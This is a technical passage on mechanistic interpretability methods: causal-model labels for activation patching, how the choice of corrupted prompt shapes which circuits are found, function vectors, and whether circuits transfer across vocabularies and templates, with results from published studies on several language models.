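An experiment may need predictions for thousands of examples, too many to work out by hand. Researchers can automate the work by writing each hypothesis as a causal model, here a small program with named intermediate variables. As in the example with sums, they run the program on the base input with one variable set to its value from the source. The output becomes the label, the answer that the network should give after the corresponding patch if the hypothesis is right.

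In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price and tells the model to say yes only if a third amount lies between them. They wrote four causal models that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether the amount is above the lower bound. The second also computes whether it is below the upper bound. The third computes the midpoint of the two bounds and compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the bracket. The fourth passes on the bracket as a whole.

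The invented example below shows how the labels differ. The base has a bracket of 3.00 to 8.00 and an amount of 5.00, so its own answer is yes. The final row, for the finished answer, is not one of Wu and colleagues' hypotheses.

| Variable taken from the source | Source: 5.50 to 8.00, amount 2.00 (no) | Source: 6.00 to 9.50, amount 7.00 (yes) | Source: 2.00 to 6.00, amount 9.00 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
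| Above the lower bound? | no | yes | yes |
| Below the upper bound? | yes | yes | no |
| Midpoint | yes | no | yes |
| Whole bracket | no | no | yes |
| Finished answer | no | yes | no |

In the middle column, both prompts have the answer yes, but two of the hypotheses predict that the patch will produce no. The midpoint hypothesis predicts no because the source's midpoint is 7.75 and the base amount differs from it by 2.75, more than half the width of the base bracket (2.50).

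Wu and colleagues copied only certain directions in each activation. They trained a method to find which directions to copy for the network's answers to match the labels. The share of matches was highest for the two hypotheses about bounds. The last column shows roughly the share they got by copying random directions instead.

| Hypothesis | Best match with labels | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
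| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lower and upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca itself answered only 85% of the questions correctly, so the hypotheses about bounds did about as well as one could expect. The result also held for new prices. Directions learned with a bracket of 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.95 on a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51, as expected if they encode the result of a comparison rather than a particular price.

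A trained search needs such checks because it can produce matches by chance. The method still reached up to 69% on a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, though always giving the most common label would have scored 66%. The match fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues applied the same directions to changed prompts.

Generating more data can't make up for leaving the true variable out of the hypotheses being tested. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can only test the causal models they think of, and Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many programs solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps.

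An unlisted variable may agree with a listed one on the available pairs, and the researcher may then attribute the effect to the listed one. With only the first two sources in the price example, the finished answer and the lower-bound comparison have identical labels. Their labels differ for the third source, but a researcher will see this only by thinking to compute the last row. Wu and colleagues drew their prices at random, so their data must include many pairs that separate the two. They also ran a relevant test, applying directions learned with "yes" and "no" to prompts that asked for "True" and "False". The best match was still 0.83, but the match dropped at the last token in the final layers, where the directions probably carried something close to the output word, much as the patch one layer later carried the finished "cod".

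The true variable may instead disagree with every listed one, in which case the labels show only that every prediction failed. If a task has only two possible answers, a mismatch doesn't show what the patch did carry, but a list of 20 groups is more informative because each wrong answer points to a particular group. Labels based on exact position alone would have been wrong for about 80% of the patches in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position is blurred by looking at which answers the model gave instead.

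Their own design may still confound two ways of counting position. The two lists in each pair have the same number of groups, so the second of 20 groups is also the nineteenth from the end. An activation that encodes position from the start therefore predicts the same answer as one that encodes it from the end. Position is most precise at both ends of the list, so a model could well be using both counts. Patching from a list of 15 groups into a list of 20 would separate the two. If the counterfactual question asked about the third group, a count from the start would select the third group of the original list, and a count from the end would select the eighth.

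## Changing letters, contents and demonstrations in question prompts

Multiple-choice questions add a step to retrieval from a list. The model must find the right option and also track which letter goes with it, because it outputs the letter rather than the content. The letters usually appear in the order A, B, C, D, so "the first option" and "option A" are the same. A researcher can separate position from letter only by changing that order in one of the prompts.

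### Swapping letters or contents

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses colour questions that state the answer, so the model needs no world knowledge. The paper corrupts each question by swapping either the letters or the contents of the correct option and another option. The corrupted prompts below are reconstructions based on the paper's description.

| | Clean | Letters swapped | Contents swapped |
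|---|---|---|---|
| Question | This object is white. What color is this object? | same | same |
| First option | (A) white | (B) white | (A) grey |
| Second option | (B) grey | (A) grey | (B) white |
| Third option | (C) black | (C) black | (C) black |
| Fourth option | (D) brown | (D) brown | (D) brown |
| Ending | Answer: ( | same | same |
| Right letter | A | B | B |
| Place of right option | first | first | second |

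Both swaps change the correct letter from A to B. Swapping the letters leaves "white" in the first position, so a component that encodes only the correct option's position should have about the same activation in both runs. Patching then traces how the model attaches the letter to the option. Swapping the contents also moves the correct option, so patching can find both components that locate the option and components that carry its letter, but it can't distinguish the two.

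The researchers patched the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line break after each option, and left individual attention heads to future work. They first trained a classifier on school science questions to recognise the right option from the state at its line break. The direction it learned also perfectly separated right from wrong colours in layers 12 to 27 of Llama's 28 and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen's 36. The researchers then copied either the whole state or only its component along this "correctness direction" from the clean run into the corrupted one.

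An experimenter can patch the state after "(A) white" into either the option with the same content or the option with the same letter. The table gives the recovery for each choice.

| Swapped | Copied to the option with the same | Llama, direction only | Llama, whole state | Qwen, direction only | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
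| Contents | content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The correctness direction works only when the patch matches options by letter. The paper concludes that this feature is tied to the letter, but a feature that records only whether an option is right would produce the same pattern. "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so its correctness value should be nearly the same in both runs, and copying it from "white" to "white" changes almost nothing. Matching by letter instead copies the value for a right answer onto "(A) grey", and the model answers A.

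The whole-state patches in the top row are more informative. They go to the same line of the prompt, where only the letter has changed, and they restore all of the original preference in Llama and three quarters of it in Qwen. The prompt still contains "(B) white" during the patch, so the models must get the letter largely from the line break rather than directly from the letter's token.

When the contents move, matching by content works better in Llama and matching by letter works better in Qwen, although the paper's text describes the Llama result as general. In Llama, copying the whole state to the same letter recovers much less than copying only the correctness direction. The paper attributes this to the full state clashing with the surrounding context.

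The paper also examines where the model settles on one option. A four-way classifier could identify the model's choice in the middle layers, right after the last option. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the classifier could still identify the position of the chosen option there, but not its letter. It could identify the letter only in late layers, close to the final "(".

With either swap, patching the directions this classifier uses had almost no effect right after the options and a large effect at the final "(". The early result is uninformative for the letter swap, because the winning option is in the same place in both prompts. The content swap does change its place, so the lack of effect there is evidence that the model doesn't use these directions at that point to choose its answer. It may instead use information at the separate options, where patching did have an effect.

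### The corrupted prompt sets the task

The two swaps therefore test different abilities, even though the clean prompt is the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue more generally in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit has to supply only the information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt helps to define the circuit's task.

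Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights. At each position, it outputs the fraction of preceding characters that are "x". Its attention head uses position information, which it receives through a direct connection from the input. Setting that connection to zero destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing the model uses, because the positions are the same in every text, so the correct circuit can omit it.

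An earlier evaluation treated the first circuit as the correct answer and found that three automatic search methods failed to recover it. Those methods replaced activations with ones from other texts. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the second circuit instead, and had all three methods test single connections, the methods recovered it perfectly.

The compiled model shows in principle that the corrupted prompt sets the task, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task scored 87% in their own test, while other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. However, some of those procedures also differ in whether they replace whole heads or single connections, or in which positions they replace. The results therefore show that a circuit's score depends on the method, but they don't isolate the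 effect of the corrupted prompt.

In the colour questions, swapping the letters tests how the model attaches a letter to an option whose position stays the same. Swapping the contents tests how it finds the correct option and gives its letter. Neither swap tests how the model recognises that the answer should be a letter. Studying that step would require a corrupted prompt that calls for a different kind of answer, such as a number.

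### Fixed counterfactuals in a benchmark

This is why Mueller and colleagues use a fixed set of counterfactuals in their benchmark. The multiple-choice task has nine, shown here for a question about the colour of salmon.

| Change | Statement | Options | Right symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Salmon meat is pink | A gray, B black, C white, D pink | D |
| Noun | A banana is pink | A gray, B black, C white, D pink | D |
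| Colour | Salmon meat is yellow | A gray, B black, C white, D yellow | D |
| Noun and colour | A banana is yellow | A gray, B black, C white, D yellow | D |
| Position | Salmon meat is pink | A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C |
| Symbols | Salmon meat is pink | 1 gray, 2 black, 3 white, 4 pink | 4 |
| Random letters | Salmon meat is pink | E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L |
| Position and random letters | Salmon meat is pink | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F |
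| Position and symbols | Salmon meat is pink | 1 gray, 2 black, 3 pink, 4 white | 3 |
| Position and colour | Salmon meat is yellow | A gray, B black, C yellow, D white | C |

Changing only the noun, the colour or both leaves D as the right letter, so there are no two different right answers between which to measure a logit difference. These changes also add another variable, whether the statement is true. Llama-3.1 8B answered 92% of the original questions correctly, but only 70% when just the noun changed and 72% when just the colour changed. Its accuracy was 96% when both changed, which usually made the statement true again. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* avoids this problem by writing "this object" instead of naming one.

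To find where a model stores the place of the right option and where it stores the letter, Mueller and colleagues use three of the nine changes. Suppose a patch copies an activation from each of these counterfactuals into the run on the original salmon question:

| Counterfactual | Output if the patch carries the place | Output if it carries the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Position | C | C |
| Random letters | D | L |
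| Position and random letters | C | F |

Changing only the position can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Using random letters can, but the place hypothesis then predicts D, which the model would also output if the patch had no effect. Only combining the two changes makes the hypotheses predict different answers that both differ from the original.

The benchmark's main results average over all three kinds of pair. If the three have equal weight, a patch that carries only the letter still scores a third when tested for carrying the place, because it gives the predicted answer on every position pair. A patch that does nothing also scores a third, because it gives the predicted answer on every random-letter pair. A score therefore has to be well above 33% to be evidence that a patch carries the place.

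In Gemma-2 2B, copying the whole residual stream matched the place hypothesis an average of 44% of the time across layers, and 77% in the best layer. Training a search for the right directions, as Wu and colleagues did for prices, raised these figures to 77% and 93%. In the middle layers, the search found the place first at the right option's letter and then at the prompt's last token. This fits the account that the model picks an option before it retrieves the letter.

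The combined change is also hard for small models. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all the original questions correctly but only 60% of those with a new position and random letters. Because the benchmark discards pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong, results for this model cover only the questions it still answers correctly with random letters.

### What fixing the pairs makes comparable

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on the benchmark. Teams submitted circuits of several sizes, and the organisers replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from the fixed counterfactuals. One score measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is best. On the colour questions with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, random circuits scored 0.73, the best existing method 0.05 and the best submission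 0.04.

Without fixed counterfactuals, a better score could mean that a team had chosen easier corrupted prompts. Fixed pairs rule this out, but scores can still differ by chance because the test set for this task has only 50 questions. The competition's table also seems to mix two test sets, since it uses the scores Mueller and colleagues reported for existing methods on their public questions, while the submissions ran on private ones. One existing method scored 0.07 on the public set and 0.12 on the private set, a larger gap than the one between 0.05 and 0.04.

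A fixed test also favours methods whose search resembles the test. On the colour questions with the same model, one method scored 0.07 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.21 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the first search is closer to the test. The ranking shows which method best isolates the difference built into these pairs, and different pairs could change the order.

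The most serious risk with a fixed set of prompt pairs is that two variables always change together. The benchmark's addition task has pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where only the first sum has a carry from the units. With these pairs, Llama-3.1 8B seemed to store the carry at the last token in the middle layers. But the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does, here from 9 to 8, so the patch may have copied that digit instead.

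Unrelated sums distinguish the carry from the tens digit. If the prompt is 17 + 25 = 42 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47 = 77, patching in "no carry" should give 32, while patching in the tens digit should give 72. On random pairs like this, patching the apparent location of the carry failed completely. Mueller and colleagues found the error because their benchmark contains both random and carefully matched pairs. With only matched pairs, every method would have scored well for finding the wrong variable.

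### Demonstrations that no longer fit

In the prompts so far, the question states the task. In a few-shot prompt, the model has to infer the task from solved examples, called demonstrations. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model should answer "dirty", because each demonstration pairs a word with its opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this inferred task.

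They corrupted the prompts by shuffling the demonstrations' outputs, so that no consistent relation connected them to the inputs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate the same idea by changing the inputs. (The shuffled prompt below is an invented example.)

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | hot → cold, big → small | clean → |
| Outputs shuffled | hot → small, big → cold | clean → |
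| Inputs replaced | house → cold, eagle → small | clean → |

The prompts differ in whether the demonstrations define a task. The query is the same in every row, and "dirty" appears in none of them. If the corruption had changed the query to "tall", patching would also have found heads that carry the query word or its opposite.

An activation from a single clean prompt could still contain the finished answer, "dirty". To avoid this, Todd and colleagues average each head's output over many clean prompts for the same task with different queries, so that the individual answers mostly cancel out. They patch this average into the corrupted run at the last token and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If "dirty" becomes more likely, the model must itself have applied the restored task to the query "clean".

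In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues chose the ten heads with the largest average effects across tasks. Most were in the early-middle layers and attended to the demonstrations' outputs. The sum of their average outputs for a task $t$ is that task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{chosen heads}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations.

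| Model | Shuffled outputs | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

GPT-J's 39.1% shows that shuffling leaves much of the information about the task intact. A prompt that pairs France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris still contains countries followed by capitals, so a model can infer the task. A head that carries only "the output is a capital" would have similar activations in both runs, so patching would tend to miss it. Replacing the inputs with unrelated words removes more information, though the outputs still partly indicate the task. The prompts without demonstrations are the stricter test because the vector has to supply all the information about the task.

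Neither corrupted prompt has a definite answer of its own. Demonstrations of another task, such as "hot → warm, big → large", would provide one. The correct answer to the same query would then be "tidy" instead of "dirty", and the researcher could compare the logits of the two words.

### The same concept in another format

Function vectors also worked outside the prompts they came from. In 20 other templates with different labels and separators, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations from 6.2% to 40.0%. After the opening 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites raised accuracy from 1.5% to 55.2%. These results encouraged the view that the vectors encode the concept itself. However, in all of these tests the model generates its own answer word.

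Opiełka and colleagues added multiple-choice questions. They tested seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms and causes, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They used Todd and colleagues' patching method but averaged each head's effect over all three formats.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting vectors grouped by format instead of by concept. Vectors from the same format type, open or multiple choice, had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors from open and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. The multiple-choice vectors stayed separate from the open ones even when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the output type doesn't explain the difference. Three heads ranked in the top ten for every format, but their vectors for the same concept were also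 nearly perpendicular across format types.

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "opposite, in multiple-choice format". This fits the vectors as wholes, but a cosine near zero doesn't rule out a shared part. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a smaller concept part $c$, perpendicular to each other. A similarity of about 0.9 between different concepts in one format means that $f$ accounts for about nine tenths of the squared length. If the format parts were perpendicular and the concept part were exactly the same in both formats, the similarity across formats would still be only

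$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|f\|^2+\|c\|^2} \approx 0.1$$

Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a better test of whether the concept part is shared.

Patching across formats suggests that the model uses some of the same components for multiple-choice and open prompts. Copying one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open English prompts raised the right answer's probability by up to 0.23. In the other direction, the largest gain was only 0.02, which may be partly because the corrupted multiple-choice prompts can give away the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the options for "unveil" are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal". A model could pick "conceal" without knowing the task, because it is the only related word, and a patch would then have little to restore.

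To find heads that do represent a concept in the same way across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used a method without corrupted prompts. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same concept were more similar. In all four models, the top five heads by this measure and the top five by patching had no heads in common. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

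They summed the outputs of these other heads into "concept vectors" and compared the two kinds of vector on an ambiguous prompt. The prompt gave three pairs of opposites, then two translations into French, and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured French. The table shows which next token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added a vector for opposites.

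| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vectors promote the English opposite whatever format they come from. The function vectors push the model towards the format they come from, and the one from multiple choice mostly makes the model output an opening bracket, as it would at the start of a letter answer.

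However, the concept vectors had little effect without demonstrations, and patching never selected the heads they came from. If these heads encode the relation between the words, mismatched demonstrations should change their activations, so the zero-effect rule can't explain why patching missed them. Either the model doesn't rely on them for this task, or other heads compensate when one of them is corrupted. Opiełka and colleagues consider both that the concept heads serve as a backup and that they detect a task which the function-vector heads then carry out. Patching the concept heads together instead of one at a time would help to test these explanations.

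## Same task, different words: copying common and rare tokens

Searching for a circuit on two sets of prompts for the same task usually yields two different circuits. To test whether this means the model solves the task in two ways, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varies only how common the words in the prompts are. The corruption always removes the same information, unlike in the indirect object task, where corrupting different names removed different information and so changed which heads stood out. Any difference between the circuits therefore needs another explanation.

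### One copying task, four vocabularies

Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. In the table, letters stand for words.

| | Words 1–5 | Word 6 | Words 7–16 | Words 17–21 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A B C D E | T | ten others | A B C D E | T |
| Corrupted | A B C D E | T | the same ten | V W X Y Z | none |

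The corrupted prompt still contains the answer, but no repetition points to it.

Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Typical words in the bands occur about 2, 8, 29 and 100 times per million tokens. Each band has 703 words, all single lowercase tokens, with the same mix of word lengths. All the words in a prompt, including the replacements, come from one band, except in a control condition that draws from all four and favours common words, as ordinary text does.

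A circuit here is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserves most of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from the corrupted prompt. The search program, ACDC, starts with all the connections and switches them to their corrupted values one at a time. If a switch changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves that connection out of the circuit. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

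### Different circuits, similar accuracy

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the circuits are identical. The accuracy columns show how often a circuit gave the right word on prompts from its own condition and from the others.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
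|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency did affect the circuits' structure. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. A researcher with only one circuit per band could easily have described separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

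The accuracy results suggest that the structural differences between circuits had little effect on performance, because the circuits worked almost as well on words from other frequency bands. Much of the structural difference was also unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three extractions from the same condition. Yet a circuit's performance on another sample's test prompts was within about 2% of its performance on its own sample's prompts.

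Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If either of two connections can do the same job, ACDC can remove one but must then keep the other, and small differences between samples can determine which one it keeps. A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M. Requiring connections to appear in all five was too strict, since the resulting smaller core kept only 14% of the accuracy in Pythia-1.4B.

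They also report that adding a band's specific connections to the five-condition core helped other conditions 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test probably added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share. They define a band's specific connections as ones found in a single condition, but the reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. Their finding that connections found in only one condition contributed almost nothing to accuracy is stronger evidence.

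In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones, a large difference that the averages don't show. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

### Verb agreement and a task with two rules

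Results from a second task support that explanation. Makou and colleagues used the subject swap from the agreement studies, changing "The curtains near the scaffold" to "The curtain near the scaffold", with nouns from one frequency band at a time. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger in this task, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

The main result held in the three bands with matched word lengths, where circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. Circuits were at most 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band, and this advantage was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. The connections found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

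To check that the method doesn't find transfer everywhere, Makou and colleagues also built a task with two different rules. The first token of the prompt is a cue that determines which rule applies. The model must either find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

Of the ten small transformers trained, seven learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs there did the reverse. The two rules therefore relied on different parts of these models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and on transfer their accuracy fell from 99.9% to 58%, not much better than choosing at random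 between the two rules' answers.

The method can therefore detect a difference as clear as two rules in nearly separate parts of a tiny model. It might still miss a slight variation on the usual route in a pretrained model, which would be harder to find. For the copying task, Makou and colleagues estimate an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model.

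### Differences the copying test could miss

Makou and colleagues limit their claim to one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all token positions at once, so if two bands used the same connection at different positions, the circuits would not show it. The circuits also do not show which features a component handles.

The corrupted prompt also limits what the circuits can show. In the standard account, copying uses Previous Token and Induction Heads, as the indirect object task does. The Previous Token Heads mark "T" as the word after "E" before the first changed word. Every circuit therefore gets the result of this step without having to include it, even if the model marks rare words differently from common ones. When Makou and colleagues set the excluded connections to zero instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance.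 We would expect this drop if the circuits depended on information from the unchanged words, although zeroing also disrupts a model in other ways.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70M, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But they patched at the layer where this worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By then the state already contains the answer, so the result shows that the model represents answers from different bands in a compatible form, but not that it computes them in the same way.

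### Families of prompts

Changing a prompt's structure can matter more than changing its vocabulary. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that single-prompt circuits in GPT-2 small form two families, one for each order of the names, with no clear division among the 15 wordings. In Pythia-160M, the circuits group by wording instead. The method uses no corrupted prompts, so the choice of corruption can't have created these families.

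The families alone are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because they too rest on structural similarity. But Name Mover Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small also receives very different signals in the two orders. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that signal would mark "Daniel", the wrong name, and the model uses more general cues about structure and repetition. A language model wrote these labels, so they are only suggestive.

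A transfer test checks whether the same connections are enough for both sets of prompts, so it could miss this kind of difference. A connection into head 9.9 may be needed in both orders but carry different information in each.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small, where the circuits for two groups of verb agreement templates had almost no connections in common. They argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every wording of a task. But most of their evidence is the overlap between circuits, which the copying experiment shows can be misleading. They also describe one case in which patching a circuit found on one prompt was meant to promote plural verbs on another, but promoted singular verbs instead.

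*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides better evidence because it tests transfer directly, both between addition prompts and between variants of three other tasks. A transfer failed if a circuit found on one variant did clearly worse on another variant than the circuit found on that other variant. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
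|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Lists of bound entities | 28 | 70 | 3 |

Copying always transferred, in agreement with Makou and colleagues, while the indirect object task rarely transferred both ways. This may be because replacing common words with rare ones changes what the model has to copy but not the clue that leads to it, whereas changing the order of two names changes which clues identify the answer. The position of the queried item in a list also matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item had a recovery of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

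Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, or one circuit may just be larger, as the circuits for rare words are. Overlap would not show which explanation is right. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.366 between the largely interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B, although the models and search methods differ.

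### Repeated samples and transfer tests

Different prompts can give different circuits even with the same template. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean when they used a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients.

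Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but what remains can still affect which connections the search keeps. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.098, and the circuit has room for only one. A new sample of prompts could easily reverse their order and change the circuit, even though the model and the template are the same.

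Méloux and colleagues repeated their search on 100 resamples of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing therefore changed the circuits less than resampling did, though the comparison is rough because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Part of the instability comes from the search method, and the scoring method that Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose gave equal or higher overlap between samples.

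To compare two templates, a researcher therefore needs several samples of prompts from each. If circuits from different templates overlap as much as circuits from the same template, there is no structural difference to explain. If they overlap less, the researcher should then run each circuit on the other template's prompts. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a circuit found on another sample of the template being tested, because even that circuit may lose some accuracy on new prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimated its margin of error by resampling only the test prompts, so some of its circuits may have failed to transfer because the prompts used to find them were unrepresentative.

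The transfer test should also keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which makes the test much easier to pass. In the copying task, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the five-condition core in Makou and colleagues' models from 12–62% to 51–99%.

Pooling templates before the search can hide differences in how the model processes them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of sums and entity lists. The circuit had a recovery of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on lists, while a circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on lists. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the circuits found on each task separately, so the search had evidently combined two mechanisms. The same could happen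 in a dataset that mixes several templates for one task.
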